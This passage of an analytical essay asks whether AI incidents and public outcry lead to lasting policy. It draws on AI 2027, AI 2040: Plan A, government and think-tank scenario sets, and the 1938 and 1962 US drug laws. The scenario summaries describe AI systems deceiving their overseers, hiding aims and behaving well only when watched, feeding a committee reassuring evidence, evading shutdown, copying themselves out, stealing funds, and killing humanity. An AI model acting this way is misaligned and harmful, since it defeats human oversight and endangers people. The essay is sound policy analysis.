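Congress responds by sending subpoenas to government officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, some because of job losses and others because of misaligned AI. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a "rogue AGI" and hold summits with India, Israel, Russia and China to demand a pause. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem, which puts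 it at the top of Gallup's poll on the question for the first time.

The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, sets up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and the company's leaders. The worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

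### One outcry and two endings

The story then splits into two endings. In the "Race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and humans go extinct. In the "Slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives. Everything before the vote is the same, so the outcome depends on how two committee members vote.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is still misaligned but more careful. It designs a successor, Agent-5, which arranges for the committee to see only reassuring evidence. In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the race continues. By 2028 people joke about the AI safety community because the disasters it predicted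 haven't happened, which is the complacency Gwern describes. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work and get contradictory lies. That finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the committee members' own fear of misalignment. But the committee in the other ending faces the same pressure and hears the same briefing, so the outcry can't explain the different result. In both endings, the leak helps create this committee, which is outside the company's sole control and can stop the work. A few executives held that decision before October. It then depends on ten people, and AI 2027 never explains what moved the two whose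 votes change the outcome.

The public gets little even in the better ending. People can't agree on what they are angry about, and Congress passes some payments for displaced workers. The President takes the most forceful measure, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This concentrates AI development more than it restrains it. By November, OpenBrain has a new model that speeds up research less than Agent-4 did, 20 times rather than 70, but people can read its reasoning. In terms of the six links from event to lasting policy, the leak leads to a demand for restraint and then to a short slowdown inside one company.

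*AI 2027* is therefore poor support for the idea that a leak would bring AI under control. It better supports a narrower claim, that a leak could force a decision that would otherwise never have come up. Even that depends on luck, because *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would have been no memo to leak.

US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance answered, "I don't know." The same response argues that readers have broadly taken *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China. If so, the story may have persuaded some of them to race harder, even though it is about the dangers of racing.

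### Stories in which no alarm sounds

Other writers leave out the outcry. In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), developers get plenty of warnings and deal with them one at a time. They train away each misbehaviour, which looks like progress, but the AI systems learn to behave well whenever somebody might catch them. In Joshua Clymer's bleaker *How AI takeover might happen in 2 years* (2025), the AI hides its aims from the company that built it, and the takeover is already under way by the time the public sees a catastrophe.

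Kokotajlo defended this kind of plot in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Luisa Rodriguez asked why OpenAI couldn't simply learn from each incident like the one at Hugging Face and fix the problem. Kokotajlo answered, much as he had in 2020, that a capable AI may bide its time, so developers have no test for the failures that matter most.

The alarm in *AI 2027* therefore depends on Agent-4 being clever enough to be dangerous and just careless enough to leave traces. If it had been slightly better at hiding, the story would have gone the way Clymer's does. With slightly less alarming traces, OpenBrain could have patched the problem quietly, as developers do in Karnofsky's story and as OpenBrain itself does after the vote to race. The alarm also requires an insider willing to talk to a newspaper, and by then OpenBrain has already sidelined or fired some employees sympathetic to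 safety concerns for fear that they would talk.

### An election about AI

The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Larsen led, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than in the project's default future.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, no single event causes the political turn. According to the year-by-year summary in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that doesn't fundamentally change anything. In 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Reporters keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas.

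Alexander contributed to the text of Plan A, but he gives only his personal opinions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He describes several "Mythos moments" that convince the government it is losing control. The phrase refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that provoked an unexpectedly strong reaction from the White House in 2026. The blogger Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that this reaction did slow AI somewhat.

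In 2029 the new president says the race must end and proposes a deal to China, which accepts. China's leaders have been worrying about job losses, social unrest and rogue AI too. They also know they are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and all new training stops while engineers install better monitoring. By the end of the year most of the world has joined.

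The alarms that lead to the deal come as a gradual series, which Kokotajlo thought in 2020 was more likely than one large shock. The election solves a problem that the leak left open, which is that attention to a newspaper story fades within weeks. An election has a fixed date, and the winner has four years to act.

A candidate who wins an election on AI could still pursue different policies. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes several paths the United States could take from 2029, and Hamamoto reports the authors' odds for each. The last column below shows Lifland's median estimates, assuming the government attempts the plan from early 2029.

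| Plan | What the United States does | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
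| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No separate figure | No figure |

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. These are the odds of each plan happening at all, so they don't distinguish a future in which nobody becomes alarmed from one in which everybody does and the president races anyway. For anyone studying warning shots, the relative likelihood of these two futures is the most important number missing from the scenario.

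Some branches show how a strong reaction could be wasted. In Plan C the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads and foreign governments. China insists on verifying any deal for itself, but the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company grudgingly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the pause ends.

Plan A could still fail after governments adopt it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that figure applies regardless of how likely adoption is, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and it still works a decade later is only about 2 to 8%. Alexander's precedents are no more encouraging. The START nuclear treaties between the United States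 and Russia held for decades but lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Rodriguez and Cox give higher odds of adoption, 5 to 20%, in their notes to the July interview. Their figure covers Plan A "or something like it", so the higher odds may reflect a broader question rather than a change of mind.

The assumption about the election has some early support. In August 2026, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. Candidates from both parties in that year's congressional elections had been quicker to back ideas such as a halt to new data centres, because voters had turned sharply against data centres. Voters can therefore make AI an election issue, but a president who won by promising to stop local data centres wouldn't have much of a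 mandate to let Chinese inspectors into American ones.

### Can a stress test assume its own politics?

AI 2040: Plan A presents its policy as a story in order to test it. It argues that most proposals for AI policy fail when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible account of their success. Friedman objects that such a test can't simply assume the political transformation on which the policy depends.

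Alexander more or less admits the charge, writing that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat" while its rivals behave as they naturally would. The story still tests a good deal, because AI 2040 had to work out why China would sign, how many chips China could hide, and how long a secret project would need to become dangerous (more than a decade, it calculates). Friedman is right that the story is no evidence that anyone will adopt Plan A, but it can still be evidence about what would happen if they did.

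The objection is stronger for the years after 2029. The United States would hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and each winner would have to recommit to the deal. Plan A projects that the share of Americans with jobs will fall from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. It relies on a dividend, starting at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and rising steeply, to make up for this. If fear of losing work helps make AI the main issue of one election, it is strange that the actual loss of most work a few years later doesn't end the agreement.

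Plan A would also require voters to accept some odd arrangements. China would put its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could seize them if the deal broke down, and America would put its own in Mongolia. Kyle Corbitt, a critic Zvi quotes, can't see Canadian voters agreeing to that, especially when their country was chosen because it's easy to attack.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement found a different gap. The story needs politicians to see AI, superintelligence and China as one problem, but most of them treat AI and China as separate issues. If candidates competed to sound toughest on AI, the reader argued, the simplest promise would win, and that might be a government takeover of the AI companies. Public hostility could then be as strong as it is in the scenario and still not lead to Plan A.

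Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story the authors consider realistic and which they merely hope for. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. Zvi reads the authors as predicting an election dominated by AI and only hoping that the winner chooses Plan A.

The main defence of Plan A is that it was never presented as likely. Kokotajlo thinks it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and is then shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Kingdon's idea of policy windows is similar. On this view, the plan may be useful even if nobody can say what the crisis will be.

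Several defenders also cite COVID-19. In January 2020 almost nobody would have predicted months of lockdown or the emergency unemployment benefits that the Trump administration soon introduced. Zvi concludes that political proposals often look hopelessly naive until the mood changes and they happen. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the deal unthinkable, but the pandemic was already killing people when governments acted, while the alarms in Plan A are mostly about what new models can do. Plan A also has to last for more than a decade, whereas the emergency benefits ended in 2021.

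In August 2026 the authors suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later, so an alarm would have less to achieve at first. Kokotajlo now agrees, partly because Chinese developers build heavily on American work, so slowing American companies would slow China as well. That weakens the argument that wins the vote in the Race ending. Starting with domestic regulation may also make Congress more important. Congress responds to the alarm with payments to workers in one story and with a transparency law that changes little in the other.

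Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't agree now on which events would lead them to consider a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25% or attacks by killer drones. Both sides could accept this because each expects events to prove it right. The agreement would in effect create the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could hold people to the agreement, because they have ignored so many earlier red lines.

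The triggers may also be too severe. When the memo leaks in *AI 2027*, American unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year and there has been no pandemic or drone attack, so none of Buterin's example triggers would have been met before the committee voted. *AI 2027* puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, two months after the leak.

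## Public reaction in government and think-tank scenario sets

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* each follow one main story, while governments and think tanks usually publish sets of scenarios that combine critical uncertainties in different ways. Public reaction can be one of those uncertainties, ranging from indifference to opposition strong enough to force a halt. It can also be part of a broader uncertainty, such as how widely people use AI, or appear only as a result of how the other uncertainties resolve. A set can also leave it out entirely.

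The British government, the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank) and a Canadian exercise for security officials have all published prominent scenario sets, and none of these sets has an axis for public reaction. Builders who include such an axis have to consider what happens at both ends of it. Otherwise, a future in which the public wins appears only if somebody happens to think of it.

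### Public trust in the British scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November, and published it in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The office discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote.

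One of the five, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", includes a strong public backlash. Technology companies control capable but specialized AI, other businesses use it to automate jobs, and the gains go to businesses. The backlash is an outcome of these conditions and isn't scored. The scenario gets the maximum score for safety, so people are presumably angry about job losses rather than dangerous AI.

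The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced that set in June 2026. It has six uncertainties, because the office separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Public trust stayed under adoption, although the same argument applies to it. "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" both score 4 out of 5 for adoption, so the scores alone don't show that the public is fairly trusting in one and holds mass protests in the other.

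The office concedes that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to significant government intervention. That seems to make trust a critical uncertainty in its own right. The office generally assumes that more capable AI is more reliable, more trusted and more used, but accepts that adoption could be low even if AI is capable.

No scenario in the 2026 set combines high capability with low use, but the earlier set had one. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, in a world where accidents and misuse did serious harm. The office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is high. The merger removed the scenario closest to one in which very powerful AI exists and most people decline to use it, though low use can have causes other than distrust.

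### Incidents and reactions in the five 2026 futures

| Scenario and adoption score | What goes wrong | How people react | What the reaction changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn (1) | AI agents delete files and attackers hijack some of them, with limited damage; hostile states use AI to sway voters | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI | Some organizations avoid AI, and some uses in healthcare, education and criminal justice don't go ahead |
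| Open Frontier (3) | Rogue systems cause outages and evade shutdown; cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure | Mixed opinion | No new policy; cultural expectations deter some sensitive uses |
| Augmented Growth (4) | Dangerous incidents, with no details | Governments cooperate; the public is fairly trusting by 2030 | More safety research and shared international standards |
| Transformation Economy (5) | Unemployment reaches recession levels; serious malicious use continues | Large protests and populist campaigns; AI is the decisive political issue | Nothing |
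| Take-Off (4) | A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server; unemployment exceeds recession levels | Decision-makers dismiss the concerns; mass protests | Nothing |

The contrast between public reactions in Slow Burn and Open Frontier is strange. In Slow Burn, AI does less harm than in most of the other futures, yet the public is hostile enough to hold it back. In Open Frontier, AI systems escape their operators, accumulate resources and coordinate large numbers of copies. These are the most alarming kind of potential warning shot, but most people still love some uses of AI and hate and fear others. Western governments have rules meant to limit the harm, but these have little influence on the developers of the leading Chinese systems. The serious fallout doesn't lead to new rules.

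The public may be calmer in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn mainly because of how the scenarios were designed. Slow Burn is meant to show the lowest plausible adoption, and a hostile public helps to produce it. Open Frontier requires moderate adoption, so the public can't be too hostile, however badly the AI behaves. AI also brings considerable economic growth in Open Frontier, and a ban would do little about models that anyone can already download. These could help explain the calm, but the office doesn't offer them as reasons.

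The evidence annex supports this reading. The office assumes that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the futures with high adoption and many lost jobs, and adds that this is true of all five scenarios. The protests in Transformation Economy therefore fail by assumption, regardless of their size. The assumption fits Slow Burn less well, since opposition there slows adoption, though it doesn't stop it.

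Augmented Growth is the only one of the five scenarios in which warning shots clearly improve safety. Earlier accidents and misuse have pushed developers to make AI safer, and American allies, including the EU, have agreed on safety standards. But development doesn't slow down, compliance is only partial, and governments suspect each other of cheating. The office doesn't describe the incidents or say who demanded a response, so a scenario writer can't learn much from this about which events lead to safety improvements.

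Take-Off also has a leaked memo, but unlike the one in *AI 2027*, it changes nothing, because governments are racing, each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. The scenario's mass protests may not be about the memo. The office mentions them alongside people's dependence on AI companions and arguments over AI rights, and does not connect them to the leak.

The office chose these five stories for their variety and declined to estimate how likely any of them is, so one successful warning shot among the five doesn't mean a 20% chance.

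### Five kinds of reaction from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. It arranged them by how fast AI improves and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones build the most advanced systems. In its summary, *The future of AI*, the think tank warns that many people underestimate how much society may resist the changes AI brings. Resistance isn't one of the two main variables, but *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells each story in sequence, so readers can usually see what people are reacting to and what happens as a result.

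**A backlash that produces a ban.** In "Decentralised Mayhem", one ending of the slow-progress scenario, an American company called OmniAI releases a powerful model for anyone to download. In December 2027 a research collective removes its safeguards. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and the public turns against the whole AI industry. Protesters gather in major capitals, but nobody can recall the model because it is already on thousands of computers.

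Governments act after a further shock, when attackers compromise thousands of American servers and the clean-up causes billions in damage. The United States, the EU and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency police powers. The ban restricts how companies release models, but not how powerful they can make them. It also helps the companies that keep their models private, even though the public was angry with the industry. These companies now sell cyber defences to small businesses that have little choice but to pay.

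In the scenario "Take-off" (a different story from the British one), terrorists use an altered open model to design a virus and release it at an airport in 2029. Cancelled flights and a lockdown stop it from spreading, though a few travellers die. People who already felt overtaken by AI are furious and now feel existentially threatened. Governments crack down on biology laboratories, monitor wastewater, speed up vaccine development with AI and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. They don't limit AI itself, and more companies release superintelligent models within months. The LessWrong analysis of candidate events would predict this response to an AI-aided attack with a pathogen.

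In "Arms Race", public protest achieves little. People in several countries demand to know what their governments are building in secret. Congress holds hearings, but officials and company heads reveal very little, and the projects continue. Both governments think AI will decide who is militarily dominant, so the public has little leverage over them.

"Silicon Blackmail" describes how companies might defeat a political response, which the British set leaves out. By late 2027, three American companies provide AI that European businesses can't do without. When the EU tries to tighten its data rules, the companies threaten to reduce their service or leave, and the EU weakens the rules. American states that propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending face the same threat. None wants to be the only state to lose access, even if all would prefer stricter rules.

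In "Diplomacy", a developer reports in 2026 that one of its models nearly managed to copy itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but the finding is too complicated to hold politicians' attention. In late 2027 another company's model, Nova, succeeds in copying itself out and steals about $140,000, mostly by phishing and emptying cryptocurrency wallets. Özcan and colleagues call this a warning shot. Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas and the US President is asking American companies to pause new deployments.

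The difference between the two events is plausible, because the model in the paper had no victims, whereas Nova robbed people who could talk to reporters. But the scenario isn't evidence that such a small theft would have such a large effect, because its starting assumptions are that a crisis leads to international cooperation and that public concern leads governments to act. Both scenario sets assume an effect of backlash without testing it. The British office assumes that backlash doesn't stop AI, and Özcan and colleagues assume here that it leads governments to act.

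Diplomacy is more informative about what happens after the alarm. Work on more capable models resumes in 2028. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but both continue to develop them internally. In one ending, an international licensing treaty follows in 2031. In the other, "Unstable Pause", the United States approves a limited exception in mid-2031 and China follows within days, so the strict ban lasts a little over two years. The ban also keeps most outside safety researchers from studying the newest models, which makes it harder to find out whether those models are safe.

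Agreement among these sets is weak evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did the two people who wrote the Canadian report. At least two of the Centre's other advisers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also helped with the 2026 British set. Several groups that read and advise each other may all describe failed protests simply because they share that expectation.

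### Why leave the response out?

The British office calls its scenarios "policy off", meaning that they contain no new action by the UK government. Officials can therefore stress-test a proposed policy by placing it in each scenario and looking for the ones where it fails. If the Open Frontier scenario already contained a ban on downloadable models, for example, a minister considering such a ban couldn't use the scenario to compare the world with and without one. The office probably has a political reason too, since newspapers could easily report an imagined British law as a government plan.

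The Canadian exercise handles policy in a similar way. In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa at a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes how the organizers combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, then chose five of the 30 resulting combinations. It also lists variables that the scenarios mostly leave out but readers may add, including citizens' awareness and attitudes. Government responses appear beside the stories as recommendations.

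In the CIGI scenario "AI Stall", public trust in AI grows because the products have become more reliable, even though criminals and terrorists have used AI to do serious economic and physical harm. In "Precarious Precipice", careless use of AI in critical infrastructure has caused local catastrophes in some countries. More and more people call for a ban on developing human-level AI, but the scenario ends before any government responds. In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a coordinated global ban that holds AI below human level. They think it would be hard to maintain but could make the world prosperous and much less precarious. This could have been a separate scenario, and probably the most useful one for studying warning shots.

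When scenarios leave policy out, terrible things happen in them and nobody in authority responds. The Government Office for Science acknowledged this problem in its first set of scenarios, calling it implausible that the British government would do nothing before 2030. In a small and hurried consultation on those scenarios, members of the public held government and regulators responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, and so expected the kind of action that the scenarios excluded.

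A reader could wrongly conclude from this omission that the harm would continue unchecked, which makes the scenario look worse than the real future would be. A reader could also wrongly conclude that a policy only has to cope with the technology itself. For example, a health department might test a plan for AI in emergency wards against Open Frontier's outages and cyberattacks and find that the hospitals could cope. It wouldn't learn what happens if patients refuse to be assessed by AI after the first outage, or if Parliament bans the system a month later.

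The Government Office for Science partly addresses this by encouraging officials to add unexpected shocks to a scenario. A backlash could be one such shock, but none of the office's three examples starts with the public. They are safety checks that fail, a leading company that pulls far ahead, and unexpected global agreement on standards.

Public trust became less prominent when the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios. The department kept the three futures with the most advanced AI, which meant dropping Slow Burn, the only one in which opposition clearly holds AI back. It also redefined adoption as how deeply the health system uses AI and whether it becomes dependent on particular suppliers, and trust was no longer part of the definition of any uncertainty. The department examined patients' experience and interviewed clinicians and regulators, so it may still have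 heard about distrust.

Policy-off scenarios can include public reaction. The office excludes only British government action, and its scenarios often show foreign governments taking control of AI companies and restricting exports. It even departs from its own rule in Augmented Growth, where the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. The office could write Open Frontier twice, once with the present mixed opinion and once with a large majority demanding that rogue systems be shut down whatever the consequences. Officials could still test policies against both versions, and some that look sensible in the first would probably be unacceptable to the public in the second.

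## Drug disasters and the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Scenario sets mostly assume what a public reaction would achieve. Past disasters offer some evidence, and American drug regulation is the strongest case for the wake-up call. In 1937 and again in 1962, news of a harmful medicine shocked the country, and Congress passed a far-reaching law within a year. Both laws, much amended, are still in force. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation often describe a tragedy angering the public and politicians responding with new rules. The two drug laws fit this account, except that much of each law was already written before the tragedy.

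### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors used against streptococcal infections, as tablets or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It began shipping 240 gallons in September.

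The elixir made patients' kidneys fail, and they suffered for one to three weeks. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, alerted the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to tracking down the elixir, and recovered all but the roughly six gallons that had caused the deaths. Some doctors hid what had happened. One in South Carolina told an inspector that no patients had died, but the inspector asked around town, found a bottle of the elixir on a mill worker's grave, and learned that four had died.

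The FDA had very little legal basis for any of this. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited false labels but not the sale of a poisonous medicine. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't, so the FDA made 25 seizures for false labeling, a charge that the agency's head, Walter Campbell, called "technical and trivial". If Massengill had called the product a solution, the agency would have had no case.

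It took only days to trace the poisonings to their source because the victims had all swallowed the same company's product and a laboratory could find the poison in the bottle. Massengill's owner denied responsibility but could not point to another cause. Few of the AI events that might serve as warning shots would be this easy to trace.

### What the deaths added to a stalled bill

Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 law in June 1933, more than four years before the poisonings. Cavers, who helped FDA officials write the first draft, recounts the bill's history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The bill extended federal control to cosmetics and advertising, tightened the rules on labels, and let the FDA act against any drug that was dangerous when used as directed.

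Several industries fought the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep that power for itself. The public hardly noticed the dispute. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

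None of the drafts required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA would still have policed drugs only after they went on sale. Cavers believed that a licensing system would protect consumers much better if it could be made to work, but that Congress would never have accepted one. He therefore thought it quite possible that the elixir would have killed people even if Congress had passed the bill in time, because the bill would only have given the FDA a better reason to seize it.

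After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill that required safety evidence before sale. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and the House put a fuller version into the main bill. For each new drug, a company now had to send the government its safety tests, a list of ingredients and a description of the manufacturing methods. It could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the government objected. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. Most of it took effect a year later, but the section on new drugs applied immediately.

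The poisonings thus made possible a kind of control that the drafters had considered unattainable. They helped the rest of the bill much less. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left advertising to the FTC. On 1 June the House passed the apple growers' clause on judicial review, which negotiators from the two chambers then weakened but did not remove. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937, but Cavers's account of these late fights suggests otherwise. Cavers also thought that some new law had been likely all along. The deaths probably led to its passing sooner, but their clearest effect was the section on new drugs, which became the law's most important part.

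Public pressure may also have mattered less than is usually thought. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, and a mother wrote to Roosevelt describing her daughter's death in detail. But five months after the law passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Legislators evidently paid attention to the deaths even though much of the public wasn't following the legislation.

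Campbell pointed out in 1937 that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. Copeland's bill was before Congress for much of that time, but these deaths and injuries didn't get it passed. The elixir, by contrast, killed over 100 people in about two months, and its victims were easy to count.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. It seemed so harmless that people could buy it without a prescription (Warsh 2018). It also relieved nausea, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries. By common estimates, more than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities, many with hands or feet growing directly from their shoulders or hips. Sales in Germany and Britain stopped in November 1961, after researchers in Germany and Australia connected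 the deformities with the drug.

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. It was one of the first applications the FDA gave to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. Canada and about 20 other countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Under the 1938 law, the application would take effect automatically if the FDA missed its deadline. Kelsey repeatedly found the company's submissions inadequate and asked for reliable evidence of safety. She held out for about a year before researchers publicly linked thalidomide to birth defects. For most of that time, the strongest argument against the drug was that nobody had properly shown it to be safe.

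Some Americans still took thalidomide, because the law let companies give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational use" with few restrictions. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the agency eventually identified 17 American cases of birth defects.

Thalidomide was mostly a near miss for the United States. Gwern predicts that people will dismiss near misses in AI, but Americans didn't dismiss this one. They could see what they had escaped, because the same drug had harmed thousands of children elsewhere. When an AI system almost causes a disaster, there usually won't be another country where the disaster did happen.

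But the near miss didn't attract attention by itself. Eight months after the withdrawals in Germany and Britain, most Americans still knew nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about the FDA "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Mintz later wrote in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media* that the tip came from an aide to Senator Estes Kefauver, who was losing a long fight to strengthen the 1938 law. Kefauver needed a shock to win support, and his office helped make a months-old foreign disaster an American political issue.

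Kefauver's main interest had been prices. His investigators found that prednisolone, a drug for arthritis, cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and almost 30 cents to buy. The bill he introduced in 1961 would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years. It would also have required proof that new drugs worked. The bill had too little support in the Senate, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, and his colleagues removed most of the measures meant to lower prices.

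On 3 August, Kennedy sent the Senate Judiciary Committee amendments to strengthen the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). The House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 on 4 October, and Kennedy signed it six days later, 12 weeks after Mintz's story. Anger about deformed babies did not bring back the price controls. In August, The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) had already called the bill a shadow of what Kefauver wanted.

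The law, known as the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, had as its main new requirement "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This did not address the harm thalidomide had done. Thalidomide worked both as a sedative and against nausea, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing safety requirement. The parts of the law that did respond to thalidomide concerned experimental drugs. Companies had to test a drug on animals before giving it to people, keep records of the trials, and, with some exceptions, ensure that investigators obtained patients' informed consent.

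| | 1938 law | 1962 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aims of the bill before the shock | Honest labels and advertising; control of cosmetics and of dangerous drugs on sale | Lower prices; proof that drugs work |
| Main loss before passage | FDA control of advertising | Measures to lower prices |
| Main response to the shock | Evidence of safety before sale | Controls on testing drugs on people |
| Time to signature | About eight months from the first deaths | 12 weeks from the *Post* story |

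Congress could act this quickly partly because bills already existed. In July 1962 it had a draft and years of hearings to work from, so it did not have to write a drug law from nothing in twelve weeks. In both cases the shock opened a policy window, and the law that passed combined the sponsor's older aims with new clauses about the recent harm. A scenario in which a strict AI law passes within months of an incident should therefore name the bill already in committee, since most of the new law can be expected to come from it.

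Two successes can't prove that a stalled bill is necessary. Congress always has many stalled bills, so a historian could probably find one before almost any law. A stalled bill more convincingly explains how fast Congress acted and why the 1962 law addressed so much besides thalidomide.

### Why the rules lasted

Public attention faded after both shocks, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict, but the rules didn't depend on it. Before 1938 the FDA had to find a bad drug and prove its case in court. Afterwards, every company had to come to the FDA before it could lawfully sell a new drug, so the agency kept getting new work regardless of press coverage. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, describes this ability to keep new drugs off the market as the FDA's most important power.

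The 1962 law strengthened this control. Under the old system, an application succeeded if officials did nothing for long enough. Now a company had to wait for approval, so delay hurt the company instead of putting pressure on the agency. The law also required companies to report harmful effects after a drug went on sale, and it let the FDA check whether drugs introduced since 1938 worked. That review was still under way 11 years later, when *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) described it. Kelsey went on to run the FDA branch that oversaw experimental drugs.

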